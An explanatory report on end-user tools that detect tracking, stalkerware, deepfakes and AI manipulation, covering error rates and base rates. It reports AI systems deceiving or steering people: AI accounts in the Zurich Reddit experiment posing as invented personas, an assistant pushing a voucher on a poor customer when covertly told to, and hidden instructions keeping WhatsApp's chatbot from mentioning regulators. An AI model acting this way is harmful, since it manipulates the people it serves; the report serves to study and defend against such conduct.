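# Tools that let ordinary people detect AI-driven persuasion and surveillance aimed at them

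## What are these tools, and what counts as one working?

End-user detection tools are programs that a person without special training can run to learn whether someone is watching, deceiving or steering them. Many deal with surveillance, including browser extensions that stop advertising companies from following people between websites, and phone apps that look for spyware or a Bluetooth tag hidden in a bag. Others judge whether a video is a deepfake, meaning a realistic recording that AI made or altered, or whether a bot runs a social media account. A few experimental programs read a conversation with an AI assistant and look for manipulation, which is roughly persuasion that works by hiding its aim, misleading, or exploiting a weakness. In each case the user knows less than the other party, and the tool is meant to narrow that gap.

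Between November 2024 and March 2025, researchers at the University of Zurich secretly ran AI accounts that replied to members of r/ChangeMyView, a Reddit forum where people invite others to argue them out of an opinion. The researchers' draft, *Can AI Change Your View?* (2025), describes the procedure. For some posts, a language model read the poster's last 100 posts and comments and guessed their gender, age, ethnicity, location and politics. Other models wrote 16 candidate replies, another model chose one, and an account posted it after a delay, typically about 15 minutes. Retraction Watch's *Experiment using AI-generated posts on Reddit draws fire for ethics concerns* (2025) lists personas including a rape victim and a trauma counsellor. *How Far Did They Go?* (Jaidka and Ahmed, 2026) analysed the 1,532 comments that the forum's moderators later released and found that two thirds claimed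 an identity for the writer or used the reader's identity.

Posters said that 18% of the personalised replies and 17% of the generic ones changed their view, compared with 3% of ordinary members' replies, so the profiling seems to have added little. The researchers also report that no member raised the suspicion that AI was writing the replies, but members may have suspected it without saying so. AI Incident Database's *META* (2025), a copy of the moderators' notice, states that the forum's rules allowed members to discuss fake AI accounts under that one post, which suggests that the rules discouraged such discussion elsewhere.

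A tool might have told one of these posters that software probably wrote the reply. It might also have searched the account's other public comments for contradictions in its life story. It could not have detected the profiling, which happened on the researchers' side and left nothing on the poster's screen. An end-user tool can use only evidence that reaches the user or that other people have gathered and shared.

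### Jobs and evidence

These tools do three different jobs. Detecting means giving a verdict, such as that a video is probably synthetic or that a phone probably has spyware on it. Explaining means telling the person what is happening and how. For example, the interface in *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster* (2026) exposes manipulative tactics during a chat with an AI model. Blocking means stopping the persuasion or surveillance, whether or not the user knows about it.

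One program can do all three. Privacy Badger is a free browser extension from the Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), an American digital rights group. It looks for trackers, which are pieces of code in a web page that record a visitor's activity, usually for a company other than the one visited. It blocks the trackers it finds and shows what it did in a menu of red, yellow and green sliders. Blocking spares the user a decision, but it requires removing the harmful part without breaking the part the user wants, which is often impossible. Privacy Badger's *Frequently Asked Questions* describes a "yellowlist" of domains that appear to track people but that websites need in order to function. The extension lets these load and tries only to remove their cookies. Separating the harmful part is even harder with a persuasive message, because the only thing to remove is the message itself.

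The evidence behind a verdict comes in five kinds, and each fails in its own way.

The simplest tools are lists of known offenders. Most ad blockers rely on a filter list, a maintained set of rules for which web requests or page elements to block. A list is easy to apply and check, but someone has to catch each offender first. For example, the ChangeMyView moderators published a list of 13 AI-run accounts about a month after the researchers told them the experiment was over.

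A tool can detect an offender by its suspicious behaviour, even if the offender is on no list. Privacy Badger blocks a third-party domain once it has detected that domain tracking the user on three separate sites. The same logic applies to conversations. *Evaluating Deception, Not Just Deepfakes* (Ho, Khushu and Raza, 2026) works through an invented video call in which a supposed chief executive demands an urgent transfer, asks for secrecy and refuses to let the employee check with anyone. Each of these is common in honest business, so the paper proposes looking for several that occur together and grow stronger as the call goes on.

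A generator may also leave traces in what it makes, such as odd frequency patterns in an image, flicker between video frames, unnatural blinking, or wording that a language model scores as unusually predictable. But other causes can produce the same traces. Schnell (2026), in *Who Wrote This?*, describes a 2023 experiment by Weixin Liang and colleagues on 91 human-written English essays by non-native speakers. On average, seven detectors wrongly flagged 61.3% of the essays as AI-generated. When the researchers had ChatGPT enrich the vocabulary, the figure fell to 11.6%. The detectors were responding to plain, predictable prose, so the essays looked more human to them after AI had edited the text. Schnell does not extend these numbers from the 2023 detectors to current ones.

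Provenance data avoids this guesswork. It consists of signed records or hidden marks, added to a file when someone makes or edits it, that show where the file came from. *Media Integrity and Authentication* (2026) therefore distinguishes detectors that look for AI media in general from those that look for one specific signature or watermark. A signed record can be strong evidence. But re-encoding a file or taking a screenshot can remove the record, as Ho and colleagues point out, so its absence proves little. A record of origin also doesn't show what the sender intends.

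The remaining kind of tool compares what different people are shown, and for some forms of steering it may be the only kind that works. If a shop quotes two customers different prices for the same item, neither quote looks wrong until someone compares them. In an experiment from *The Customer Never Sees the Goal* (Jiang, Li and colleagues, 2026), a simulated airline customer asked an AI assistant whether to take a $150 voucher or a $420 refund, adding that money was extremely tight. With no further instructions, the assistant recommended the refund 20 times out of 20. When told to promote the voucher, it recommended the voucher and gave the customer's lack of money as the reason. The researchers could see the steering because they had both sets of replies, but a real customer would see only one reply, which would read like friendly advice.

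Similar hidden instructions exist outside experiments. *WhatsApp help pages hid 102 AI orders, one barring regulator referrals* (Rijo, 2026) reports that in October 2026 the data deletion company Redact found 102 blocks of invisible text in WhatsApp's help pages. One block, on the page about deleting an account, told an AI not to recommend contacting any data protection authority. WhatsApp said that the text was meant for its own support chatbot and that a bug had exposed it. Someone chatting with that bot would have had no way to notice that the advice was missing.

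### Error rates and the base-rate problem

Most detectors score each item they check and raise an alarm when the score passes a threshold. The detection rate, also called recall or sensitivity, is the share of real cases that the detector flags. The false positive rate is the share of harmless cases that it wrongly flags. Lowering the threshold raises both rates. Schnell shows that this trade-off can't be eliminated when some texts could have come from either a person or a machine, because even the best possible detector will sometimes be wrong about them. When the two sources are equally common, the lowest possible error rate is half the overlap between their probability distributions.

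When an alarm goes off, the user wants to know whether it is right. These two numbers aren't enough to determine that, because it also depends on the base rate, which is how common the thing sought is among everything the detector checks.

Schnell's example uses a detector that catches 95% of AI-written essays and wrongly flags 5% of human-written ones. Suppose it checks 10,000 essays, of which 100 are AI-written. It correctly flags 95 of those, but it also flags 495 of the 9,900 human-written essays. Only 95 of the 590 flagged essays, or about 16%, are AI-written.

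The general formula, which *Trustworthy synthetic visual media* (2026) also gives, is short. With base rate *b*, detection rate *d* and false positive rate *f*:

share of alarms that are right = *bd* / (*bd* + (1 − *b*)*f*)

Applied to the same detector at other base rates, it gives very different answers.

| Base rate | Real cases in 10,000 | Correct alarms | False alarms | Share of alarms that are right |
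|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 2 | 5,000 | 4,750 | 250 | 95% |
| 1 in 10 | 1,000 | 950 | 450 | 68% |
| 1 in 100 | 100 | 95 | 495 | 16% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 10 | 9.5 | 499.5 | 2% |

The formula also shows that when the base rate is low, reducing false positives helps more than raising the detection rate. At a base rate of 1 in 100, raising the detection rate from 95% to 100% lifts the share of correct alarms only from 16% to 17%. Cutting the false positive rate from 5% to 1% instead lifts it to 49%. *The Base-Rate Fallacy and its Implications for the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (Axelsson, 1999) makes the same argument about software that watches computer networks for break-ins, where false alarms are the limiting factor because attacks are rare.

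A clean result is more reassuring in the same example. Only 5 of the 9,410 essays that pass without an alarm are AI-written, so a clean result lowers the chance that an essay is AI-written from 1 in 100 to roughly 1 in 1,900. This assumes that the 95% detection rate applies to the item being checked, which it may not if the item came from a generator that is new to the detector. For this reason, *Trustworthy synthetic visual media* warns against treating a clean result as proof that something is authentic.

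Base rates depend as much on the situation as on the technology. Someone who scans a phone because an ex-partner keeps quoting private messages is more likely to be monitored than someone who scans out of curiosity. Ho and colleagues suggest running checks only at high-value moments, such as a large payment, when fraud makes up a bigger share of the cases checked. They also concede that base rates are rarely known precisely, and recommend calculating results across a plausible range.

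Researchers often sum up a detector's performance with the AUROC (or AUC), which is the chance that the detector scores a random real case above a random harmless one. A value of 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. The AUROC is useful for comparing detectors because it does not depend on the choice of threshold. It also does not depend on the base rate (how common real cases are), which is a serious gap for users. Ho and colleagues describe a defence that stops 90% of attacks and interrupts 1% of legitimate conversations. If 1 conversation in 100 is an attack, 47.6% of its interventions are justified, but at 1 in 10,000 only 0.9% are, even though the underlying detector's AUROC is the same in both settings.

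The percentage a tool displays can mislead in a similar way. Most people would take "98% AI-generated" to mean a 98% chance that AI wrote the text, but Schnell notes that it could equally be a rescaled model score or an estimate of how many sentences look machine-made.

Researchers can measure false positive rates when they can find material that must be harmless. *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content* (2026) uses web pages collected from 2019 to 2021, before capable language models existed, so every flag on them is a mistake. Detection rates are harder to measure because researchers need real cases that someone has confirmed by other means, and such a sample leaves out the cases nobody discovered.

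### Five tests of a working tool

Whether a tool works for its user depends partly on its error rates on a benchmark, but also on how well it performs outside the laboratory, how much harm its false alarms do, whether people use it, whether its warnings change what they do, and how long it stays effective once opponents adapt.

Detectors often perform worse in real use than in laboratory tests. Ho and colleagues attribute this to new generators and to the compression that social media and video calls apply, which can erase the traces a detector needs. On modern AI content, the best detector in *LAION-Mobile* (2026) reached an AUROC of only 0.624.

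The harm a false alarm does depends on what follows it. A tracker blocker that makes a mistake may break a web page, but the user can switch it off for that site. If a detector wrongly flags a student's essay as AI-written, the student may be accused of cheating. Ho and colleagues argue that more false alarms may be justified when an alarm prompts a callback before a large transfer than when it blocks routine calls. False alarms can also do harm over time. *Intrusion Detection*, a University of Texas lecture on network security, warns that frequent false alarms can lead people to disable a system or ignore it.

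Whether people use a tool is a separate test of whether it works, because it can't protect those who never install it. EFF wanted Privacy Badger to work well without requiring any settings or knowledge from the user. But to install it, users must click past a browser warning that the extension can read data on every site they visit, and EFF tells them they are right to be alarmed.

A correct warning may change nothing if it arrives after the money has gone or the person dismisses it. Ho and colleagues therefore count an attack as prevented only if the victim never completes the harmful action, and they want a comparison group without the tool, since some people would have refused anyway. In their example of a success, which involved no detector, someone asked an impersonator of a Ferrari executive a question that only the real executive could have answered.

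The remaining test is whether a tool keeps working once its opponents adapt. Most measurements test detectors against opponents who are not trying to beat them, or have not yet begun. *Media Integrity and Authentication* cites research in which deliberate attacks pushed some deepfake detectors below a 30% detection rate. Ho and colleagues expect attackers to adapt as soon as they learn what a system checks for, and they recommend holding a defence fixed while testers try new attacks on it. Opponents can also adapt by behaving better. A company that stops tracking people who have sent an opt-out signal will eventually drop off Privacy Badger's block list, and EFF lists better behaviour by advertisers among its goals for the extension.

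## Do tracker blockers work, and how did trackers fight back?

Tracker blockers work well when a tracker sends data openly to an advertising company's own address. The industry has mainly responded by collecting the data in other ways, some of which blockers have only partly stopped.

### What happens when a page loads

When someone opens a news site, the browser requests the page from the publisher's server. The page contains instructions to fetch more things, such as images and scripts, and many of these come from third parties, which are companies other than the one whose site the person is visiting. Vekaria, Beugin and colleagues (2025) report in *SoK*, a survey of research on web tracking, that 92% of web pages have at least one third-party tracker.

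A common example is the Meta Pixel, a script that site owners install to measure and target their ads on Facebook and Instagram. According to *PixelConfig* (2026), the script sends Meta a message each time a page loads, with a number that identifies the site's copy of the script. The message can include a cookie, a short text stored in the browser that lets Meta recognise the browser on later visits. It can also include details the visitor types into a form, such as a name, email address or phone number. Meta uses all this information to look for the visitor's Facebook account.

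Before a request leaves the browser, a blocker checks the address against the rules in its filter lists and cancels the request if one matches. Two widely used lists are EasyList, mainly for ads, and EasyPrivacy, for trackers. Google Analytics, which measures visits for site owners, is present on 53% of websites, and *SST-Guard* (Jazlan, Gamero-Garrido and colleagues, 2026) notes that one rule against the Google Analytics address used to protect people on all of them.

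Some ads arrive as part of the page itself, so a blocker has no separate request to cancel. A filter list can instead include rules that tell the browser to hide an element of the page, identified by its name or position in the code. Hiding the ad does not retrieve any data the page has already sent.

Privacy Badger blocks a domain after detecting it tracking users on three sites. This works because a tracking company normally uses the same domain everywhere. If the company used a different domain on each site, none of them would reach the three-site threshold.

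### Did Google's extension rules weaken blockers?

A blocker can do only what the browser allows, and Google, which makes Chrome, also sells advertising. In December 2020 Google released a test version of Manifest V3, a new specification for Chrome extensions. Under the old one, Manifest V2, a blocker could examine each request and decide what to do with it. Under V3 it has to give Chrome a list of filtering rules in advance, and Chrome applies them. *Privacy vs. Profit* (Lukic and Papadopoulos) gives the limit as 30,000 rules per extension, less than half the number in EasyList. Chrome also shuts down an extension's background code after 30 seconds without activity.

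Google said the change would make extensions safer and faster, since malicious extensions had used the old powers to steal data. Critics called it the death of ad blockers. According to Goethe University's *Does Google Really Eliminate Ad Blockers?*, Google then significantly changed the rules, so Lukic and Papadopoulos tested an already softened version in 2025.

The researchers compared the V2 and V3 versions of Adblock Plus, AdGuard, Stands and uBlock Origin, whose V3 version is a separate extension called uBlock Origin Lite. Ten copies of Chrome visited each site at the same time. One had no blocker, eight had one blocker each, and the last had all four V3 blockers. Each copy accepted the site's cookies, reloaded the page and scrolled down, while other extensions counted ad slots and requests to known trackers. The researchers then subtracted each blocker's counts from those of the copy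 without one. They ran the procedure five times and obtained consistent results for 924 popular sites that carry ads.

The V2 blockers removed an average of 1.46 ads per site and the V3 blockers 1.42, a difference that could be due to chance. The V3 blockers stopped slightly more trackers, 16.3 per site compared with 14.5 for the V2 blockers.

| Blocker | Trackers blocked per site, V2 | Trackers blocked per site, V3 |
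|---|---|---|
| Adblock Plus | 8.9 | 10.8 |
| AdGuard | 16.7 | 16.7 |
| Stands | 11.3 | 16.5 |
| uBlock Origin | about 21 | about 21 |

For users, the choice of blocker mattered more than the switch from V2 to V3. With default settings, uBlock Origin stopped about twice as many trackers as Adblock Plus, and running the other three blockers alongside it added nothing. The only visible drawback of V3 was cosmetic. Two people compared screenshots and found that V3 blockers left empty boxes in place of ads in about a fifth of cases, while V2 blockers never did.

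The experiment visited home pages from a European address, with the blockers on their default settings, and tested display ads but not video ads. Most of the sites were popular, but a limit on the number of rules should do the most damage on obscure sites, whose trackers may need rarely used rules. A smaller test on 185 sites of widely varying popularity also found no difference, but Lukic and Papadopoulos still consider the question open. They also had to leave out sites with defences against blockers. Because they recognised trackers by their third-party addresses, their counts would have missed any tracking that went through the visited site's own address.

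### Detection and disguise

A site can detect a blocker by having the visitor's browser request an address that is on the usual filter lists. If the request fails, the site shows a message asking the visitor to turn the blocker off, and may withhold the page until they do. Filter list maintainers can respond with rules that let the test request through or hide the message.

*From Third-Party to First-Party* (Böttger, Khouja and colleagues, 2026) found such messages on 32 of 2,300 popular sites, or 1.4%. The figure for ordinary users is probably higher. The researchers tested their own experimental rules instead of the usual lists, and those rules did not block the addresses that sites use to check for blockers. The researchers also failed to get usable screenshots for 29% of the sites.

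Another response was to disguise the tracker as part of the visited site. CNAME cloaking does this through the domain name system, which translates website names into the numerical addresses of servers. A CNAME record in that system makes one name an alias for another. *A machine learning approach for detecting CNAME cloaking-based tracking on the Web* (2020) gives an example in which the owner of example.com makes the subdomain a.example.com an alias for a server at tracker.com. The browser addresses its request to a.example.com, so a rule against tracker.com does not match.

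Jazlan and colleagues cite a study by Dimova and colleagues that found CNAME cloaking on 9.98% of the 10,000 most popular sites and reported that its use grew by 21% over 22 months. A blocker can look up the alias and check the name behind it against its lists, as uBlock Origin does in Firefox. But a site owner can avoid this check by pointing the subdomain directly at a server's numerical address, which leaves no second name to look up. Among the sites that Jazlan and colleagues found sending Google Analytics data to a subdomain of their own, 73.5% pointed the subdomain directly at an address and 26.5% used a CNAME record.

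### Fingerprinting

Browser fingerprinting stores nothing on the user's device, so there is nothing to delete. *Beyond the Crawl* (2025) describes how a script collects details such as the screen size and graphics chip, which together can single out one browser among many. In canvas fingerprinting, the script has the browser draw an image containing text and then reads the image back. Devices draw fonts slightly differently, so the image helps tell them apart.

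Estimates of how common fingerprinting is vary with the sample and the method. One earlier study reviewed in *Where You Are Changes What You Get* (Chouaki, Agarwal and Siby, 2026) found canvas fingerprinting on over 5% of the top 100,000 sites, and another found it on 1.6% of the top million. A third, which analysed what scripts do as they run, found some form of fingerprinting on more than 10% of the top 100,000. The share of people affected is much larger because people visit many sites. In the browsing records that *Exposed* (2025) analyses, 91.7% of users encountered canvas fingerprinting at least once.

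Location matters as well. Chouaki and her or his colleagues' method makes this clear.

Researchers visited the same popular sites from Algeria, Germany, India, the United Arab Emirates and the United States. Fingerprinting through WebRTC, a browser feature for video calls that can reveal a device's network addresses, was 11 to 15 times as common for visitors from Algeria or the Emirates as for those from Germany or the United States. A figure measured in one country may therefore be badly wrong for another.

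Blockers can stop the fingerprinting scripts on their lists, and browsers such as Firefox have their own protections. Neither can simply forbid scripts to read the browser and device details used for fingerprinting, because websites also use those details to check logins and detect fraud. Lukic and Papadopoulos cite a 2017 study by Georg Merzdovnik and colleagues in which blockers struggled with fingerprinting scripts and lesser-known trackers.

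After a user deletes their cookies, a tracker can also recognise the browser by its fingerprint and write the old identifier back. Vekaria and colleagues cite a 2022 study that found this on at least 1,150 of the top 30,000 sites.

### Protection built into browsers and phones

Only about 31.5% of internet users worldwide use an ad blocker, according to an estimate that Lukic and Papadopoulos cite. Browser protections that are on by default can also protect people who don't use one. Between 2018 and 2020, Safari and Firefox began blocking third-party cookies by default or keeping a separate set for each site, so a tracker can't use one cookie to follow a person across sites.

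Researchers differ on how much blocking third-party cookies reduces tracking. Vekaria and colleagues report that nearly 90% of websites now set first-party tracking cookies, which belong to the visited site, and that third-party scripts set 96% of these. They say browsing without third-party cookies is now much like browsing was before browsers restricted them. But Jazlan and colleagues cite a study in which removing third-party cookies cut a tracker's ability to re-identify users by more than half.

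The browsers made it harder to follow people across sites but did not reduce the number of companies that try. A tracker can use a first-party cookie to see what someone does on one site, but it can't connect that person's visits to different sites with that cookie alone. It also needs something that stays the same across sites, such as a fingerprint or a code computed from the person's email address.

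Since 2021, Apple has required iPhone apps to ask permission before tracking people across other companies' apps and websites. If the user refuses, the phone withholds its advertising identifier, a number that lets different companies combine their records about the same phone. Apple also forbids apps to use fingerprinting instead, but this depends on Apple catching the apps that do it. *Bridges to Self* (Vlummens, Girish and colleagues, 2026) cites several studies that found app stores' reviews of apps to be of limited use in enforcing privacy rules. The permission prompt also doesn't cover what a company records about people inside its own app, or trackers on web pages opened in a browser.

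### Tracking through the site's own server

In August 2020 Google introduced a server-side version of Google Analytics. In this version, the browser sends data to a server at an address the publisher controls, rather than straight to Google, and that server passes the data on to Google. A browser extension can see only the first step, which looks like normal traffic to the visited site.

Other companies followed and openly advertise the benefit. Meta tells advertisers that ad blockers affect its server-side product less than they affect the Meta Pixel. The Interactive Advertising Bureau, a trade body, recommended server-side designs partly to "mitigate ad-blocking threats".

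SST-Guard, the detector that Jazlan and colleagues built, works because the browser still has to collect the same information. A publisher can change where the data goes and what each item is called, but the values usually keep their format. The detector looks for values in that format in requests, cookies and the page's script variables. In a test on sites where Google's own debugging tool had confirmed server-side tracking, it caught 97.5% of the tracking requests, and 98.3% of the requests it flagged were tracking requests. On 223 sites, the publisher had encoded the contents of the requests. Checking requests identified only 7 of these sites, while checking cookies and script variables identified 216.

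Jazlan and colleagues found server-side Google Analytics on 6,314 of the 150,000 most popular sites, or 4.2%. The EasyPrivacy filter list blocked 93.5% of the requests, probably because most publishers had kept Google's standard path, which a general rule can match. But on 166 sites it blocked none of the requests. After the researchers reported this, the list's maintainers added 26 rules.

Böttger and colleagues report much bleaker results. They visited up to 25 pages on each of about 25,000 sites, and on over 54% of the sites they found first-party cookies that last more than 90 days and seem to contain a personal identifier. EasyList and EasyPrivacy would have blocked only 27.5% of the addresses that supplied the scripts using these cookies.

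The two studies' results differ partly because they counted different things. Jazlan and colleagues looked for one product, while Böttger and colleagues counted any cookie that could serve for tracking. When Böttger's team checked 100 cookies by hand, 33% could track people across sites but also had other uses, such as detecting bots, and 7% had no direct connection to tracking. They also counted each script address once, so a script on a single site counted as much as one on thousands of sites, whereas the 93.5% figure counts requests. Neither team could observe what the servers did with the data.

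In response, Böttger and colleagues wrote 181 new blocking rules that ignore the domain and look for combinations of parameters typical of tracking requests. In a test, the rules caught 63% of tracking addresses that existing lists had missed, and wrongly matched 3% of harmless addresses.

Even with a false positive rate of 3%, nearly half of the blocked addresses would be harmless if 1 address in 20 were a tracker of this kind. Blocking them seems to do little damage, though. Of the 1,465 home pages the researchers could judge by comparing screenshots, only one stopped working properly.

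YouTube has used both detection and server-side delivery against ad blockers. In 2023 it began warning viewers who used a blocker, and then stopped playing videos for some of them unless they turned it off or paid for a subscription. Blocker developers changed their rules, and YouTube changed its detection code in response. In 2024 it tested inserting ads into the video stream on its own servers, which leaves blockers no separate ad request to cancel. Lukic and Papadopoulos did not test video ads, so their reassuring result on Manifest V3 does not cover them.

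### From the browser to the phone app

In 2025 Vlummens and colleagues discovered that Meta and the Russian technology company Yandex had been linking people's web browsing to their phone apps. The companies did this through localhost, an address that lets programs on the same device communicate without going over the internet.

On Android phones, the Facebook and Instagram apps listened on localhost while running in the background. When the user opened a site with the Meta Pixel in a browser, the script sent its cookie value and the page's address to Meta, and sent the same cookie value to the app through localhost. The user was normally logged in to the app, so when the app forwarded the value to Meta, the company could connect the visit to a named account. Clearing cookies, private browsing and VPNs did not prevent this. Yandex's apps sent data in the other direction, giving the script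 on the page the phone's advertising identifier and other device numbers.

In April 2025 the researchers visited the 100,000 most popular sites with a browser that imitated an Android phone. Visiting from the United States, they found 17,368 sites making localhost connections through WebRTC, and Meta was responsible for 99% of them. Yandex's method appeared on about 1,300 sites. When they returned to the affected sites without accepting cookies, the Meta Pixel still made the connection on 78% of them.

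Yandex had been doing this since February 2017. Its apps waited about three days before they began to listen, longer than researchers usually run an app in a test. Meta started in September 2024 and changed its technique several times. In May 2025, after the researchers privately alerted Google, Chrome's engineers announced they would disable the WebRTC technique Meta was using. A few weeks later, the Meta Pixel switched to a variant. Both companies stopped on 3 June 2025, the day the researchers published their findings.

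Ordinary blocklists had already offered some protection, even though their maintainers did not know about the method, because a script that never loads cannot send anything to the app. The Brave browser blocked all the domains involved, and DuckDuckGo's browser missed only three, which Yandex rarely used. Firefox blocked the Meta Pixel only in its Strict mode, but the technique that Meta mainly used did not work in Firefox anyway.

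Chrome first blocked the ports, or numbered channels, that the two companies had used. Since October 2025 it has asked users for permission before a website can connect to their device or local network. As of January 2026, this permission check covered ordinary web requests, but it covered WebRTC only as an experimental option. Vlummens and colleagues found other ways around the new protection, though no sites that were using them. They saw no such tracking on iPhones, where apps have less freedom to run in the background. The tracking would still be possible there, since a test app kept listening for connections by claiming to play audio.

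### Ads in ChatGPT

For now, blockers can easily handle the ads that have begun to appear in AI assistants. According to *Testing ads in ChatGPT* (2026), OpenAI began showing ads on 9 February 2026 to logged-in adults in the United States on its Free and Go plans. By August it had launched them in the United Kingdom, Mexico, Brazil, Japan and South Korea. OpenAI chooses the ads based on the topic of the conversation, the user's past chats and their earlier responses to ads. It says ads do not influence ChatGPT's answers, and it labels them as sponsored and keeps them visually separate from the answers.

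Because of that separation, a rule can hide the ad and leave the answer intact. AdGuard's *ChatGPT ads hit the Web* predicted that any decent blocker could do this in a browser, but said ads inside Android apps were much harder to block. Adblock Plus states in *Ads are coming to AI. So far we've blocked 16 million* (Cornelius, 2026) that its filters caught the ads from the first day.

Adblock Plus' *Ads inside AI* reports that Adblock Plus and its sister product AdBlock blocked about 25 million ads on ChatGPT between 30 April and 17 August 2026. The figure counts each time a public filter rule identified and hid an ad. It comes from a company with an interest in showing that its product is needed, and it leaves out ads that matched no rule and so got through.

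Hiding an ad does not stop OpenAI from using the conversation to select it. Users can turn off personalisation based on past chats in ChatGPT's settings, but AdGuard notes that the current chat will still have some influence on which ads appear. The blocking rules also work only while the ad is a separate part of the page. An ad written into the answer would need a different kind of blocker.

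## Can people find out that their phone is spying on them?

A good scanner finds most commercial stalkerware on an Android phone. But many abusers can watch someone without it, through an ordinary app or that person's own accounts, which scanners mostly don't flag. Detecting spyware built for governments takes different tools.

Stalkerware is commercial software that someone secretly installs on another person's device to spy on them. Unlike an advertising company that tracks strangers across websites, the person who installs stalkerware is often the target's partner or ex-partner, who may be able to pick up the phone and may notice when the spying stops.

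### How stalkerware gets onto a phone, and what it sends

To install most stalkerware, an abuser needs physical access to the phone. Installation often takes less than a minute, according to *Stalkerware Test 2025* (2025), a report by AV-Comparatives, an Austrian lab that tests security software. Some abusers give their victim a new phone with the software already on it. Google bans stalkerware from its Play store, so the abuser usually downloads it from the maker's website, which is known as sideloading, and then grants the permissions it requests. The app typically removes its icon, runs in the background and sends what it collects to the maker's server, where the abuser can view it on a web page. Several makers have secured their servers so badly that victims' messages and photos leaked onto the open internet.

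*Thwart Me If You Can* (Jadhav, Bao and Bindschaedler, 2025) analysed over 8,400 samples of Android stalkerware. The Coalition Against Stalkerware, an alliance of security companies, survivor networks and digital rights groups, had collected the samples by December 2022. About 91% tracked the phone's location, 72% contained code for recording calls and 70% could read text messages. Only 7% logged keystrokes. In 39% of the samples, the abuser could trigger actions such as audio recording by sending the phone a text message. Collecting data only on command also drains the battery less, so the victim has less reason to suspect anything.

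Google has added many privacy protections to Android, and the researchers examined whether these had hampered stalkerware. Since Android 10, for example, users can let an app see the phone's location only while the app is open. Android 12 added an icon that appears whenever an app uses the microphone or camera. The researchers found that stalkerware makers had reacted to such changes, but found little sign that the apps could do less. Of 335 samples written for Android 11 or later, 136 still logged calls, although Android 11 had narrowed the permission involved.

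The protections depend on the phone's owner responding to its prompts, but during a stalkerware installation the abuser responds to them. About 9% of the samples were tutorials that did no spying and requested no permissions, but guided the abuser through installing the real app and changing the phone's settings to suit it. Stalkerware reads chats through accessibility services, which are features that read the screen aloud or press buttons for disabled users. The samples predate Android 14, which restricted sideloaded apps' use of these services. Jadhav and colleagues expect the restriction to have a significant effect.

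### How well scanners find it

A scanner mainly compares the apps on a phone with a database of known stalkerware. It can recognise an exact copy by its hash, a short code computed from the file's contents. It can also look for suspicious combinations of features, such as a hidden icon, administrator rights and access to messages. Members of the Coalition share samples, so one company's discovery can help the others' customers.

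Companies still disagree about which apps to flag. *Stopped in its Tracks* (2021), by the German testing lab AV-TEST, points out that nobody has the authority to decide what counts as stalkerware, so one company may flag an app that another leaves alone.

In September 2025, AV-Comparatives and EFF tested 13 security products against 17 popular stalkerware apps. They bought the most expensive version of each app and installed it on a Samsung phone running Android 15, following the maker's instructions even when these said to turn off the phone's protections. They then ran each security product and counted a detection if the product showed the user a clear warning.

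| Products | Apps detected, out of 17 | Detection rate |
|---|---|---|
| Malwarebytes | 17 | 100% |
| Bitdefender, ESET, Kaspersky, McAfee | 16 | 94% |
| Avast, Avira, F-Secure | 15 | 88% |
| Norton, Sophos | 14 | 82% |
| G Data | 11 | 65% |
| Trend Micro | 10 | 59% |
| Google Play Protect | 9 | 53% |

Google Play Protect's result matters most because it is the default scanner on so many Android phones and the only one many people have. The low score did not surprise EFF. Because Play Protect is so common, some stalkerware makers include instructions for disabling it.

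Seventeen apps is a small sample. A scanner that detects 84% of all stalkerware would still get a perfect score on 17 randomly chosen apps about one time in 20, so the test can't show that Malwarebytes is better than the products just below it. The gap between the top and bottom of the table is too large to be due to chance. The published results also don't include false positive rates, so a user can't work out from them how likely an alarm is to be right.

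The best antivirus products have become better at detecting stalkerware since the first tests. In an AV-Comparatives test in November 2019, Android products detected between 30% and 95% of the stalkerware, according to SoS-VO's summary, *Stalkerware Detection Rates Are Improving Across Antivirus Products*. When the lab repeated the test in May 2020, nine of the ten products did better, according to the Coalition Against Stalkerware's *Antiviruses Detect Stalkerware More Effectively Than Before*. In the 2021 test, G Data detected all of the stalkerware, but according to EFF the next-best products detected only 80–85%. In 2025, five products detected at least 94%.

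Some scanners that did well in 2021 did much worse in 2025. G Data's detection rate fell from 100% to 65%. Trend Micro detected all 29 stalkerware apps in AV-TEST's July 2021 test but only 10 of 17 in 2025. Different labs used different apps, so these figures don't measure a decline precisely, but they suggest that a four-year-old test is a poor guide to choosing a scanner. Play Protect did poorly in both years. In 2021, AV-TEST found that it detected 31% of stalkerware apps.

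Scanners may also be doing better because they have fewer products to keep up with. In AV-Comparatives' *Stalkerware Detection Test 2025* (2025), EFF's director of cybersecurity, Eva Galperin, notes that several popular brands now sell the same underlying software. She suggests that American regulators have made the business less attractive, and that some abusers have switched to cheap Bluetooth tracking tags. Stalkerware is still in use, however. Kaspersky's *Half of adults have experienced tech-enabled abuse, but most don't recognize it* (2026) reports over 34,000 affected users in 2024–2025, a figure that includes only cases detected by Kaspersky's own products.

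Stalkerware makers also target the scanners. One app in the 2025 test stopped Norton's product from working properly. Jadhav and colleagues found apps that look for security software during installation and advise the abuser to remove it or mark the stalkerware as safe. AV-TEST therefore recommends checking a security app's settings for disabled scans and apps that someone has told it to ignore.

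### Ordinary apps and known passwords

Many apps that people use to spy on a partner also have legitimate uses, such as finding a lost phone or monitoring a child. Researchers call these dual-use apps.

In 2018 Rahul Chatterjee and colleagues tested 40 apps from the Play store that claimed to detect spyware. According to their slides, *IPV spyware*, they installed each one on a phone alongside apps suitable for spying on a partner and recorded what it flagged. They judged none of the 40 adequate, because none treated dual-use apps, which have a legitimate purpose but can also be used to spy, as a threat.

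Better databases would not solve this problem, because a scanner can't tell from an app's code whether the phone's owner consented to it. A location-sharing app contains the same code whether a couple agreed to use it or one of them secretly installed it on the other's phone. If a scanner flagged every app that could be used for spying, most of its alarms would concern apps the owner knows about and wants. Almansoori, Gallardo and colleagues (2022), in *A Global Survey of Android Dual-Use Applications Used in Intimate Partner Surveillance*, note that such apps are easily available because they have legitimate uses. Later papers differ on how many the survey found among about 52,000 Play store apps. Jadhav and colleagues give 854, while *Surveillance Disguised as Protection* (2025) gives 3,988.

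Unlike a scanner, a trained technologist can ask a person questions. Freed, Havron and colleagues describe an approach called clinical computer security, in which a technologist meets with a survivor of abuse to discuss their concerns and check their devices. By 2019, technologists in a New York City project of this kind had met with 44 survivors, who brought 105 devices. The technologists inspected 97 of these by hand and scanned 75 phones and tablets with a purpose-built tool that flags dual-use apps as well as known spyware.

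The tool flagged 79 apps. Eighteen had nothing to do with abuse. The other 61 were dual-use, and the owners recognised all but one, an app for controlling home surveillance cameras. A short conversation was enough to clear almost everything on the list, which might have alarmed an owner reading it alone.

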